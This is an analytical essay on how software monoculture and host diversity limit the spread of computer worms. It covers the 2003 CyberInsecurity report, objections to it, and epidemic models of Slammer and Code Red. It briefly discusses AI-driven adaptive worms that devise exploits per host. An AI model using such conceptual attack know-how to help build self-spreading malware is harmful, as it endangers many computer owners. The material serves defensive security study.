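# Software monoculture and host diversity as limits on how far computer worms can spread

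## How worms spread and what would limit their damage

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, without a person directing each step. Worms first gained wide notice in 1988, according to *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). They remain one of the few means by which one person can harm millions of strangers with a single act. The number harmed depends on how many machines have the weakness that the worm uses. Since the late 1990s, security researchers have argued that worms are easier to spread because so many machines run the same software. They call this condition software monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, and argue that a mixture of systems would limit the damage. Their argument assumed that a worm's author chooses its methods of attack before releasing it. AI models that can work out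 an attack on the spot put that assumption in doubt.

### A worm in an office

An accountancy firm might have 40 machines on its network: 30 laptops with the same operating system, six phones, two Linux servers, a printer and a smart television. Each is a host, meaning a machine a worm could run on. The laptops share files through a small program that waits for messages from other machines. Its programmers made a mistake, so a message longer than they allowed for spills into neighbouring memory, and the laptop runs the excess as if it were part of the program. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit. A message built to take advantage of it is an exploit.

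Three weeks ago the maker of the operating system released a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and six of the 30 laptops have installed it. On Monday an employee brings in one of the other 24, which picked up a worm on a hotel's network over the weekend. The worm sends the same message to every address on the office network. The message has no effect on the phones, servers, printer and television, because they do not have the file-sharing program. The six patched laptops discard it. An unpatched laptop runs it, fetches the rest of the worm and starts sending messages too. If the number of infected laptops doubles every minute, all 24 have the worm within five minutes. Then the spread stops, because no other host in the building has the flaw. The susceptible share, the fraction of all hosts that the worm can infect, is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

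A flaw is wormable if an attacker can exploit it over a network with no action by the victim, because a worm can then use it to spread. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) applied the term to a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, because an attacker needed neither a login nor any help from the user. It compared the danger to WannaCry, the worm that spread around the world in 2017. The flaw affected Windows 7 and several older versions but not Windows 8 or 10. If an owner had set the feature to require a login first, a worm could not use the flaw, although an attacker with a valid password still could.

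Some worms need a user's help to spread, such as the email worms of the early 2000s, which relied on someone opening an attachment. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that the line between these worms and viruses, which attach themselves to files and need a user to spread them, is not sharp. Worms that need no help spread fastest, and most of the argument about monoculture concerns them.

The flaw in the office example was an N-day, a published flaw that some hosts have not yet patched. If the worm had arrived a month earlier, before the maker had fixed the flaw or perhaps even known of it, the flaw would have been a zero-day and the worm would have infected all 30 laptops. Patches shrink the share of susceptible hosts, but only as fast as people install them. Microsoft's *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019), published later in the same month as the company's first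 warning, cited reports that nearly one million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable to the Remote Desktop flaw.

A worm's payload is any code it carries apart from the code that spreads it, such as a routine that encrypts files or sends spam. Weaver and colleagues found that the most common case by far was a payload that was missing or did not work. A bug in the spreading code usually stops a worm, but a worm with a bug in its payload can still spread.

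### An author who pays once

Most ways of breaking into computers require additional work for each victim. Someone who wants to read a particular executive's email has to learn what software she uses and whom she trusts, and hardly any of that work helps with the next executive. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of online crime, uses this fact to explain why so few of the nearly two billion people then online were harmed in a given year, though many neglected basic precautions. An attacker who must spend effort on each victim needs victims of well above average value, and most people are not worth the trouble. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would take far more effort than the names are worth.

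The cost per victim of a worm attack falls as the worm spreads. If an attack costs F to prepare and a further c for each victim, attacking n hosts costs F + cn, or F/n + c per host. A human intruder's c is large, but a worm's is close to zero, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues stress in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, because each copy makes the next one on a machine that somebody else bought and pays to run. In a hypothetical case, an exploit that costs $100,000 to develop works out at ten cents per host if the worm reaches a million hosts. For the same money, a team that charges $1,000 per break-in would break into 100.

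Most of F goes into the exploit. Weaver and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that an attacker can write and test the scanning code and payload in advance and reuse them across worms. They noted that in worms that scan for their victims, only the exploit is specific to the software under attack. Slapper's author did more or less this, putting a new exploit into the source code of an older worm, Scalper. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly conclude that the main bottleneck for present-day worms is developing exploits that need no action by the victim, give a high degree of control and work on more than ten million systems.

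Spam, like a worm, costs the attacker almost nothing per target. But each host a worm infects becomes another machine that scans for victims, whereas a spam message does not help send the next one. The economic argument that most people are safe because they are not worth attacking also assumes that the attacker wants a profit. An attacker who wants disruption does not need any single victim to be worth attacking.

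In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver describe what an attacker could do with control of a million hosts. The attacker could flood chosen sites with traffic from too many directions for the defences of the time to handle, and could search every infected machine for passwords, card numbers and old email. The attacker could also sow confusion by corrupting that information or sending false or confidential material from a user's own desktop. Staniford and colleagues thought a million hosts was a reasonable goal for an attacker, and ten million perhaps within reach.

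### Two routes to a society-wide attack

Very few attacks on computers disrupt a whole society. In 2003 a trade association published *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists, including Geer and Pfleeger, as a warning against Microsoft's dominance. The report claimed that there are two ways for an attack to cause such disruption. Either the target is unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls or an airport's flight control, or the attack, once started, spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next.

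Attacks on unique targets and cascades call for different defences. A society can list its unique targets and assign its best people to protect them. Geer and colleagues believed that advanced countries had largely done so. This was optimistic, since they conceded in the same passage that finding enough trained people was "a tall order". No society can protect every home computer this way. Spare machines do not help against a cascade either, because a backup with the same flaw is vulnerable to the same exploit. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended software diversity.

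Many programs fetch and install their own updates. Weaver and colleagues noted that early versions of these update systems did not check where an update came from, so an attacker needed only to serve a false one. An attacker who takes over an update server can compromise many ordinary hosts through that single target, without any of those hosts infecting another. The harm still depends on how many machines run the same software, so monoculture is a problem for more than worms, although the argument about it began with them.

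### The damage ceiling

Call the most harm that a single release of a worm could do its damage ceiling. It is the number of hosts the worm can reach multiplied by the harm done on each:

damage ceiling = N × s × h

Here N is the number of hosts in the population, s the susceptible share and h the average harm per host reached. If the worm in the accountancy firm destroys $500 worth of work on every laptop it infects, the ceiling is 40 × 0.6 × $500, or $12,000. The same calculation works for a country. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, reported that Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson had tried to describe the worst plausible worm that could strike the United States through widely used Windows services. They estimated $50 billion in damage across some 50 million computers, or about $1,000 a machine. Their calculation was crude and was meant to show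 how seriously to take the threat.

The susceptible share in the formula can be much smaller than a product's market share. Weaver and colleagues estimated that about ten million machines were running IIS, Microsoft's web server, when the Code Red worm attacked it in 2001. The worm infected about 360,000 of them, under 4%, although it had probably found nearly every vulnerable server that was open to the public internet. The harm per host, h, must also include harm beyond the infected machine. The Slammer worm of 2003 carried no malicious payload, but its traffic choked networks badly enough to stop cash machines and ground flights, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues recorded in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Because h can rise with the number of hosts infected, the formula is more a way to account for damage than a law.

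A worm's speed is a poor guide to how many hosts it can infect. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and infected at least 75,000 hosts, while Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000. Moore and colleagues could not count every machine that Slammer hit, but they thought it probably infected fewer than Code Red did. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that would deliberately spread slowly, hidden in ordinary traffic, and argued that it could take over upwards of ten million hosts. In an office with 24 vulnerable laptops, a worm that doubled once a day would take about five days to infect the same machines that a fast worm could infect in minutes, provided that nobody intervened.

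A slow worm may never reach most vulnerable hosts, because people have time to install patches and disconnect machines. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, before people could respond. Network operators began blocking its traffic within the hour, which relieved the congestion but did not save any appreciable number of machines. Speed also makes unpopular software worth attacking, even though fewer hosts run it. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could spread through a population of only 20,000 vulnerable hosts in under an hour, whereas earlier worms would have struggled to find so few targets.

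Expected damage is the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do. Halstead and Righetti give the example of an attack with a 20% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $10 billion, for an expected damage of $2 billion. An attack with a 2% chance and a cost of $100 billion has the same expected damage. An insurer with enough money might treat the two alike, but a government deciding what it could recover from should distinguish them by their ceilings, the most damage each could do. The damage a past worm did also doesn't show how high its ceiling was. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of WannaCry, which an accidental kill switch halted after seven hours, at around $1 billion, and think that a worst-case version could have cost on the order of $100 billion.

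The other factor in that multiplication is the likelihood that anyone attacks, which Halstead and Righetti divide into capability and willingness, meaning whether an actor could launch such a worm and whether the actor would want to. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005. Better security has since put this beyond most of them, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Such a change can make a catastrophe less likely without reducing its possible size. But the possible size of an attack also affects willingness to launch one. Staniford and colleagues expected worm authors to study the most uniform and widely used services hardest, because these offered both faster spread and a larger haul. Variety among hosts might therefore discourage some attacks, though the main argument for it is that it limits how large an attack can get.

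That limit existed because, for most of the history of worms, every worm was a fixed-repertoire worm. It carried a set of exploits that its author had chosen before release, and it could not infect hosts without those particular flaws. The printer and the television in the accountancy firm escaped infection on Monday because they were different from the laptops, not necessarily because they were more secure. The printer might still have had its factory password, and the television might not have been updated in years.

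An adaptive worm, which uses an AI model to work out a new attack for each host, could try each host's weaknesses in turn. Guan and colleagues have built such a worm, which runs its model on the machines it captures, and tested it on an isolated network. In October 2026 Arntz reported, in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, that small AI models might be capable of spreading across vulnerable smart devices within months.

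A worm with a fixed set of exploits can infect only hosts that have one of a few particular flaws. Software diversity limits the damage by reducing the share of hosts with those flaws. An adaptive worm can infect any host with a flaw that its model can find and exploit before somebody stops it, so two machines can both be susceptible even if they have no flaw in common.

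## The monoculture argument, premise by premise

The Morris worm of 1988 could infect only a few types of machine, and researchers noted the following year that variety among computers protects them. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley recalled this observation in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997) and added that they knew of no security system that made use of it.

Forrest and colleagues began with an analogy to biology. An ecosystem that a few species dominate is prone to fire, infestation and disease, and a species with little genetic variation has similar problems. They accepted that manufacturers had good reasons to sell identical copies. Identical machines are cheaper to make, behave consistently, run the same applications and are easier to debug and maintain. But this consistency also helps attackers, because a script developed on one machine will probably work on thousands of others.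 If attackers had to tailor each intrusion to a particular machine, they would need far more effort, and only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking. Those sites could afford stronger protection. In effect, Forrest and colleagues wanted to raise the effort per victim, which a worm keeps close to zero. Their method was artificial diversity, meaning automatic random changes to each copy of a program, so nobody would have to buy a different product.

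Six years later, *CyberInsecurity* turned the idea into an argument about markets. Its lead author, Daniel Geer, wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005) that Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for computers, and that he and his co-authors had only put the whole case in one place.

### The 2003 report and its reception

The report appeared on 24 September 2003. Its seven authors were Geer, Charles Pfleeger, Bruce Schneier, John Quarterman, Perry Metzger, Rebecca Bace and Peter Gutmann. Gutmann later told the NZ Herald that Geer "wrote 99 per cent of it".

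Geer and colleagues cited two market-research firms to show that Microsoft dominated the desktop. IDC put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com put its market share above 97%. Servers were much more mixed. Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, reported that Microsoft did not have even a majority of them and that Geer and colleagues declined to discuss servers on their launch-day call with reporters.

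The report's publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members included Sun Microsystems and Oracle, both direct competitors of Microsoft. The CCIA had backed the American and European antitrust investigations of Microsoft. It also wrote the report's introduction, in which it accused Microsoft of making its software more complex to shut out rivals illegally. Geer said the report was a personal initiative that neither the CCIA nor anyone else had funded, and the CCIA's president said his organisation had no part in the content. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) nevertheless suggested that the authors might have undermined their independence by accepting such a publisher. Microsoft was a founding member of Americans for Technology Leadership, the group that attacked the report most loudly.

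Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that earned a good deal of its income from Microsoft. @stake dismissed him the day after the report came out and, according to Computerworld's sources, backdated the dismissal to 23 September, the day before publication. An unnamed official at the firm attributed the dismissal to "ethics and respect for clients" and said the report's content was not the issue. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, reported that a spokeswoman denied that Microsoft had applied any pressure. Schneier, who sat on @stake's advisory board, thought there had been pressure, even if it was unspoken. He also found it odd that Geer lost his job for saying something researchers had been saying since the Morris worm.

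The quarrel over motives made it harder to see that the report made two separate complaints about Windows, that nearly everybody used it and that Microsoft had built it badly. To support the second, Geer and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as their competitors. Assuming that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they inferred that Microsoft's products would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They did not count any flaws, so that figure depends entirely on the assumption. The monoculture argument does not need the figure. Metzger told reporters that a world in which every machine ran Mac OS X would have the same problem, and Gutmann said the same of Linux.

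### The argument in seven premises

Geer and colleagues did not number their claims, but the argument runs as follows:

1. Most hosts run one operating system.
2. Copies of that system share its flaws.
3. An exploit that works on one copy therefore works on every copy that lacks the patch.
4. A worm can reach all of those copies.
5. Different products have different flaws.
6. A mixture of products therefore caps the share of hosts that one exploit can take.
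7. The cap is worth its cost.

The report's examples were Slammer and Nimda, a worm from 2001. Geer and colleagues wrote that these worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers", nearly all of which had the same vulnerabilities. Slammer was a poor example because it needed Microsoft's database software, which only a small share of Windows machines had. Nimda suits the argument better because it could use any of five vulnerabilities, but a worm with five exploits is already built to handle some variety among its targets.

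### What the report asked governments to do

Geer and colleagues proposed several remedies, though reporters on the launch call came away with the impression that there were few. The most specific is a cap on each operating system's share of the installed base. They wrote that monoculture risk would become moot if no operating system could exceed 50% in any critical industry or in a government.

They opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies. Instead, they wanted regulators to make Microsoft offer its applications on many platforms. Under one version of the rule, Microsoft could not release Office for Windows until it had Linux and Mac versions with equivalent features. Alternatively, it would have to document and standardise the protocols of Exchange, its email server, and other interfaces so that competitors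 could write substitutes. They thought it would be better still to break Office into components with open interfaces. If governments left the monopoly in place, they wanted users to be able to sue when a security flaw harmed them.

The report closed with three steps that Geer and colleagues thought would help even on their own. Microsoft should publish the interface specifications of the main components of Windows and Office. It should encourage other firms to supply alternatives to those components, as "plug and play" had done for hardware. And it should work with other vendors to define future interfaces, the way internet engineers agree on new protocols.

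The 50% cap would have done less than its proponents claimed. If an exploit worked on every copy of Windows, reducing Windows' market share from 97% to 50% would cut the maximum damage by a little under half. That is a large reduction, but a worm that infects half of a government's computers is still a disaster. Geer himself later cited work by Sean Gorman of George Mason University, which found that the danger rises sharply once a single platform reaches 43% of the communicating machines. An operating system at the 50% cap would already be past that point.

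Ten days after publication, House members questioned the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture. Geer recorded with some bitterness that the department went on to equip itself with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software. The National Science Foundation gave Forrest and Mike Reiter of Carnegie Mellon University $750,000 to study the question.

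### Machines that run the same system still differ

The most common objection was that no software monoculture existed. Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, pointed out that his computer had a mixture of default settings, patch levels, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus signatures that hardly any other machine would match. He called the whole concept of monoculture in software "ridiculous". Microsoft's Dave Aucsmith similarly objected in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003) that nobody had made clear what "essentially the same software" meant.

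Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, replied that machines form a monoculture when they share a vulnerability widely enough to cross some critical threshold, even if they are not identical, and that their owners may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it. This definition is better, but it weakens part of the original argument, because market share is only a rough guide to how widely a vulnerability is shared.

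Schneier, who co-wrote the report, came to accept much of Ranum's point. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) noted that the Storm worm had affected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%. The rest had current antivirus software, sat behind firewalls or differed in some other way. But Storm spread mainly by email, so many people also avoided infection by ignoring the message. This makes it weaker evidence about worms that spread without any help from users.

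The protection that ordinary variation gives depends on the flaw. Differences in patching can protect many hosts against an N-day, though fewer than one might hope. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it exploited was six months old, and Microsoft was issuing a new patch about every six days. Geer and colleagues found that home users fell behind because they did not understand the patches, and operators of critical systems because they did not dare install them untested. Differences in patching give no protection against a zero-day, though firewalls and settings may still help. In his 2004 debate, Geer argued that unknown flaws were the real risk in choosing a monoculture, since every copy has them and the people most likely to have found them are professionals.

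### Where the crop analogy holds

The comparison with farming persuaded many people who were not computer specialists. Schneier used the Irish potato famine of 1845–49, when one rot destroyed the single variety Irish farmers had planted, whereas South American farmers traditionally grew many varieties, each suited to its own soil and climate. Geer preferred the example of the boll weevil, an insect that ruined cotton growers in the American South.

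The analogy is right about one thing, which is that variety protects against a threat nobody has identified. A farmer who plants ten varieties does not need to know which blight is coming. Stamp (2004), in *Risks of Monoculture*, made this the centre of his comparison. He began with Blaster, a worm that infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in under a month in August 2003, and argued that a more diverse market would have left fewer systems susceptible.

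The analogy with crops fails partly because software offers so few varieties. Schneier observed that South America had hundreds of varieties of potato, while a buyer of operating systems had two or three realistic choices, and he concluded that "two is little better than one". That seems too harsh if the aim is to limit a catastrophe, because a country in which half the computers still work is much better off than one in which none do. The analogy also fails because computers, unlike fields, must share protocols to communicate. Stamp noted that software diversity cannot stop an attack on a protocol that every system has to follow.

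Aucsmith and Geer drew opposite lessons from the Krebs (citric acid) cycle, by which most living things release energy from food. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith took the cycle as evidence that nature standardises whatever works efficiently. Geer replied in the debate the following year that genes this basic are also the best protected that living things have, but neither point settles how many operating systems a society should run.

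The crop analogy also depends on whose survival matters. A species can recover from an epidemic if a tenth of its members survive and breed, but a hospital whose computers are infected is helped little by other hospitals having chosen different software. The analogy therefore works best for governments and others who must think about the whole population of computers, and worst for a firm choosing its own software.

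### Attackers choose their targets

Worm authors can and do target popular software deliberately, whereas a potato blight does not choose the most widely planted variety. Stamp thought this made the case for diversity stronger in computing than in biology, because attackers can expect more spectacular results from a monoculture and so attack it more often.

Yet the same intelligence helps attackers get around diversity. A month before the report appeared, Cowan (2003) warned on the Bugtraq mailing list against borrowing ideas from engineers who protect systems from random faults. Two different pumps are unlikely to fail on the same day by chance, but an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. The defender also spends about twice as much to run both.

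Geer addressed this objection in his 2004 debate with Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. He said that an intelligent opponent merely speeds up evolution, and that selection works the same way whether mutations are random or deliberate. But the speed matters. If a blight needs 20 years to overcome a second variety of potato, farmers can breed a third in that time. A worm's author can obtain exploits for both systems before releasing the worm, so both can fail on the same day.

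To put Cowan's estimate in money, suppose, as in the earlier example, that an exploit costs $100,000 and a worm reaches a million hosts, at ten cents each. If those hosts were divided between two systems, a second exploit at the same price would raise the cost to 20 cents per host. With ten systems the cost would be a dollar, still far less than the $1,000 that a team of human intruders might spend on each break-in. A handful of systems therefore does little to make an attack unaffordable for a well-funded attacker, but it can limit the damage by an attacker who has only one suitable exploit. Adaptive worms matter to the argument because such exploits are scarce and an adaptive worm might make them plentiful.

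### Less popular systems and their flaws

For diversity to help, the systems people move to must also be reasonably secure. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Michael Gartenberg of Jupiter Research objected that diverse operating systems would still have security problems and would cost more. A less widely used system has fewer users to report faults and fewer specialists looking for them, so a serious flaw may last longer.

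Attackers also spend less time on minor systems. Geer claimed in 2003 that Microsoft's near-monopoly of the desktop attracted nearly all the attacks. A company that moved to Linux then probably did escape many worms, regardless of the quality of Linux's code. This benefit shrinks as others follow, since a system with 40% of the market is worth an attacker's attention. It is also unreliable. The Witty worm of 2004 attacked a security product that few internet users had installed, and it appeared within 48 hours of the flaw's disclosure.

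The cap on losses requires the two systems to have different flaws, but the second need not be better than the first. Whether their flaws differ depends on their code. Products with different names may share components, and programmers working separately often make the same mistakes.

### One weak system may be enough

Inside a single organisation, variety can help an intruder. In October 2007, computer scientists and security specialists met to consider an Air Force plan to run virtually the same software on all new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University wrote up the findings, and Schneider submitted them to the Air Force in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008).

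They divided attacks by who introduced the weakness. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by whoever set up the machine, such as a service left open. Technology attacks exploit errors by the people who wrote the software. Trust attacks exploit the designers' assumption that machines within a group can rely on one another. An intruder who breaks into any machine in the group can use it to attack the others. If the machines differ, the intruder has a wider choice of flaws to use for the first break-in.

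The benefit of diversity depends on trust between machines. As an invented example, suppose each operating system has a 10% chance in a given year of suffering a successful attack, independently of the others. A firm that runs one system has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. A firm split evenly between two has a 19% chance of some loss but only a 1% chance of losing everything, and its expected loss is still 10% of its machines. But if an intruder on one half can always cross to the other, the firm has a 19% chance of losing everything, almost double the risk of running one system.

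Geer's own calculations from 2005 assume that kind of network. He supposed that a single infected machine would bring down a whole enterprise, and asked how small each user's risk must be for the enterprise to have an even chance of escaping. If each of y users has a probability x of infection, the chance that at least one is infected is:

1 − (1 − x)^y

For 5,000 users this reaches 50% when x is about 1 in 7,200, and for 100,000 users when x is about 1 in 144,000. In the comments on Schneier's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005), a reader rightly objected that the formula treats infections as independent, although machines with the same software and patches tend to be infected together. When infections cluster, a firm's chance of having no infections is higher than the formula implies. The formula also has no term for diversity. It shows why a large firm should have internal barriers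 that keep one infected laptop from reaching every other machine, whatever software the firm runs.

The same article contains an arithmetic error that made the problem look ten times worse. Geer took a figure of 30,000 computers captured each day, assumed each stayed captured for 100 days, and divided by 200 million computers in the world to conclude that criminals controlled perhaps 15% of desktops. Those inputs give 1.5%.

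### Who pays for variety

Aucsmith's main argument was that firms standardise to cut costs. Standardising makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and custom applications don't need a separate version for each system. He wrote that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design fault grounds one type.

After Slammer disrupted its operations in Houston, Continental Airlines considered diversifying its computers. Andre Gold, its director of information security, told eWeek (2006) that the decision came down to economics, since each additional system needed its own specialists. An executive at a financial institution feared spending the whole budget on variety and having nothing left to secure it. The research firm Gartner had published very similar arguments within weeks of the 2003 report, as RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted. By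 2006, Gartner analyst John Pescatore was telling eWeek that the economics favoured standardising.

Money spent on a second system can also reduce security directly. Schneier argued in 2010 that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by less expert administrators. A firm with two good administrators may be able to secure one system well but not two. This is the best argument for consolidation, because it does not depend on valuing convenience above safety.

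But a society can have diversity without every firm running several systems. Readers commenting on Schneier's essay pointed out that one farmer can grow one or two varieties while the region grows many. Aucsmith's airline comparison leads to the same conclusion. If a fault grounds one model of aircraft, the airlines that chose it stop flying and the others continue. The cap that Geer and colleagues proposed applied to an industry or a government, so a power company could have kept using only Windows if enough of its competitors had chosen something else.

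Firms would probably not diversify on their own. Popular products have more support and more trained staff, so each buyer has a reason to pick what others have picked, even though the internet as a whole would be safer with more variety. Stamp called this a tragedy of the security commons. He also doubted the popular remedy of making software companies liable for flaws, because it might favour the richest companies and leave the market less diverse. Geer and colleagues had recommended a form of liability without discussing that possibility.

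Charney objected to "forced diversity" and doubted that it would work. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports his point that Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network. By that reasoning, he said, society would need millions of operating systems, not two. His example shows that limiting the number of infected hosts may do little to reduce congestion, which also affects machines the worm cannot infect. His argument is much weaker for a worm that destroys the files on each host it enters, because halving the infections would roughly halve the loss.

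### Whether Windows Vista vindicated Geer

In March 2006 Microsoft announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would place key parts of a program at random positions in memory, so that an exploit could not rely on finding them in the same place on every machine. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". He said the idea had gone from something that could get a person fired to a product plan at Microsoft in under three years.

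His co-authors were less triumphant. Bace thought Microsoft was "coming around", mainly because of its interest in virtualisation, which lets one machine run several isolated systems. Quarterman dismissed the idea that Microsoft's improvements had made the internet safer, and Schneier thought the world was at more risk than in 2003 because Windows had spread into mobile and embedded devices. Windows still had 97% of the desktop market. The following year, Whitehouse (2007) tested the released version of Vista for the security company Symantec and reported in *An Analysis of Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows Vista* that predictable patterns made the randomisation less effective.

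Vista supported Forrest's argument more than Geer's. Microsoft had accepted that identical copies were dangerous and had adopted the kind of remedy that Forrest and colleagues proposed in 1997, random variation among copies of one product. It had not accepted the 2003 report's recommendation that customers run fewer copies of Windows.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued that the conventional view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture with automated diversity was a sensible defence. They told the Air Force to proceed with its uniform desktops, because a single configuration prepared by experts would prevent many configuration attacks, and to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista for its randomisation. Once configuration mistakes became rare, they expected attackers to move on to flaws in the software itself, where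 the random variation would help.

The advice depended on configuration mistakes being the most common way for attackers to get in. The workshop's participants believed this but had no data to confirm it. Randomisation stops an attack only with some probability, and often does so by crashing the program, which is a poor outcome for a military system that has to stay running. The participants also could not find a principled way to measure a network's diversity, or to compare the security of a uniform network with that of a mixed one.

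## How diversity slows or caps spread: the mathematics

Epidemic models allow part of the comparison that the Air Force workshop could not make. They can show how much a given amount of diversity slows a worm, and when diversity stops it outright. The models simplify real software by treating a platform as a group of hosts that share the same flaws, so an exploit for one platform works on every host in that group and on no others.

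### A worm that scans at random

Code Red and Slammer found their victims by trying internet addresses at random. Staniford and colleagues described such a worm with a single equation. Let i be the fraction of susceptible hosts that the worm has already infected. Let K be the number of hosts that one copy infects per unit of time at the start, when nearly every susceptible host is still clean. Then:

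di/dt = K × i × (1 − i)

The factor i appears because every infected host scans for others to infect. The factor (1 − i) appears because, as the worm spreads, a growing share of the vulnerable hosts it finds are already infected. The solution is an S-shaped curve in which the number of infected hosts doubles every 0.69/K at first, then levels off as i approaches 1.

Diversity affects K. If each copy tries r addresses a second, and V of the A possible addresses belong to susceptible hosts, then:

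K = r × V / A

Slammer's published figures give a good test of this. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy of the worm scanned about 4,000 of them a second in the early phase, and that the worm infected at least 75,000 hosts. With these figures, K is about 0.07 per second and the doubling time is 9.9 seconds. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds, give or take one. Since 75,000 was a minimum, a true figure of 88,000 hosts would explain the difference. Moore and colleagues also gave a rate of about seven new infections per copy per minute, which would mean doubling every six seconds. The measured doubling time fits the scan rate better than it fits this infection rate.

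Doubling every 8.5 seconds corresponds to a K of 0.082 per second. Suppose that only a tenth as many hosts had run the vulnerable software:

| | 75,000 susceptible hosts | 7,500 susceptible hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Time from one infected host to 90% of susceptible hosts | under 3 minutes | about 23 minutes |
| Most hosts the worm can infect | 75,000 | 7,500 |

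If only 7,500 of the 75,000 hosts run the vulnerable software, the cap falls tenfold and each doubling takes ten times as long. The whole outbreak takes only about eight times as long, because a smaller population needs fewer doublings. The worm still infects practically all the vulnerable hosts, since K affects how fast it spreads but not how many hosts it eventually infects. The 67,500 hosts on other software are safe, but the vulnerable ones gain only 20 minutes, which is too short for anyone to protect them.

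In reality they might have gained less. If all 75,000 copies had kept up 4,000 scans a second, they would have sent 300 million a second, but the traffic peaked at about 55 million because the copies were competing for bandwidth. In the journal version of the analysis, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), the equation fits the data extremely well until the scan rate abruptly levels off. The real worm therefore took up to ten minutes, not three. A tenth as many copies would have sent at most 30 million scans a second, so they would have competed less for bandwidth.

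Delay helps defenders more against a slow worm. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 1.8 per hour to Code Red's outbreak on 19 July 2001. (That implies doubling every 23 minutes, faster than the 37 minutes that Moore and colleagues reported.) At that rate the worm would need about eight hours to spread from one host to 90% of its 360,000 victims. With a tenth as many susceptible hosts, it would need about 70 hours to reach 90% of them, which is long enough for many owners to install a patch.

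Code Red also showed this effect in practice. It switched itself off at the end of 19 July and started again on 1 August with the same code, but K was then only about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable hosts had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. The fall came from patching, but moving the same hosts to a different platform would have lowered K in the same way.

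Diversity slows a worm only if the worm has to search for targets. Staniford and colleagues described how a worm's author could avoid the search by compiling a list of 10,000 to 50,000 probably vulnerable machines before the release. Each copy of the worm passes half of its remaining list to the next host it infects. Even if only 10–20% of the listed machines are vulnerable, the worm infects all the vulnerable ones within seconds and so skips the early phase that normally takes up most of an outbreak. The list does not change the cap on the worm's spread, because the exploit still works only on the platforms it was written for.

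### When owners clean their machines

The scanning equation assumes that an infected host stays infected. If owners clean their machines, a worm has to infect new hosts faster than it loses old ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, credits Kephart and White's 1991 work with showing that a computer virus persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. The threshold is still standard in such models. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) derives one for a population that includes recovered and vaccinated machines.

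The simplest version takes a few lines. Suppose that an infected host infects β others a day when every host it tries is susceptible and clean, and that owners clean a fraction δ of infected hosts each day. An infection then lasts 1/δ days on average, and in a full monoculture it leads to R = β/δ new ones. R is the worm's reproduction number. If only a share s of all hosts is susceptible, the number falls to R × s. With y as the infected fraction of all hosts:

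dy/dt = β × y × (s − y) − δ × y

When y is very small, the right-hand side is close to (βs − δ) × y, which is positive only if R × s is greater than 1. The worm dies out if R × s is 1 or less; otherwise, the infected fraction settles at s − 1/R. *On the Malware Front* (Kooij and van der Molen, 2012) derives the same result for a population in which some hosts are immune and cleaned hosts can be reinfected.

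With k equal platforms and a worm that carries exploits for m of them, s is m/k. If R is 5 in a full monoculture, the reproduction number becomes 5m/k. For a worm with one exploit:

| Equal platforms | Share of hosts with the flaw (the cap) | Reproduction number | Share infected at any time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
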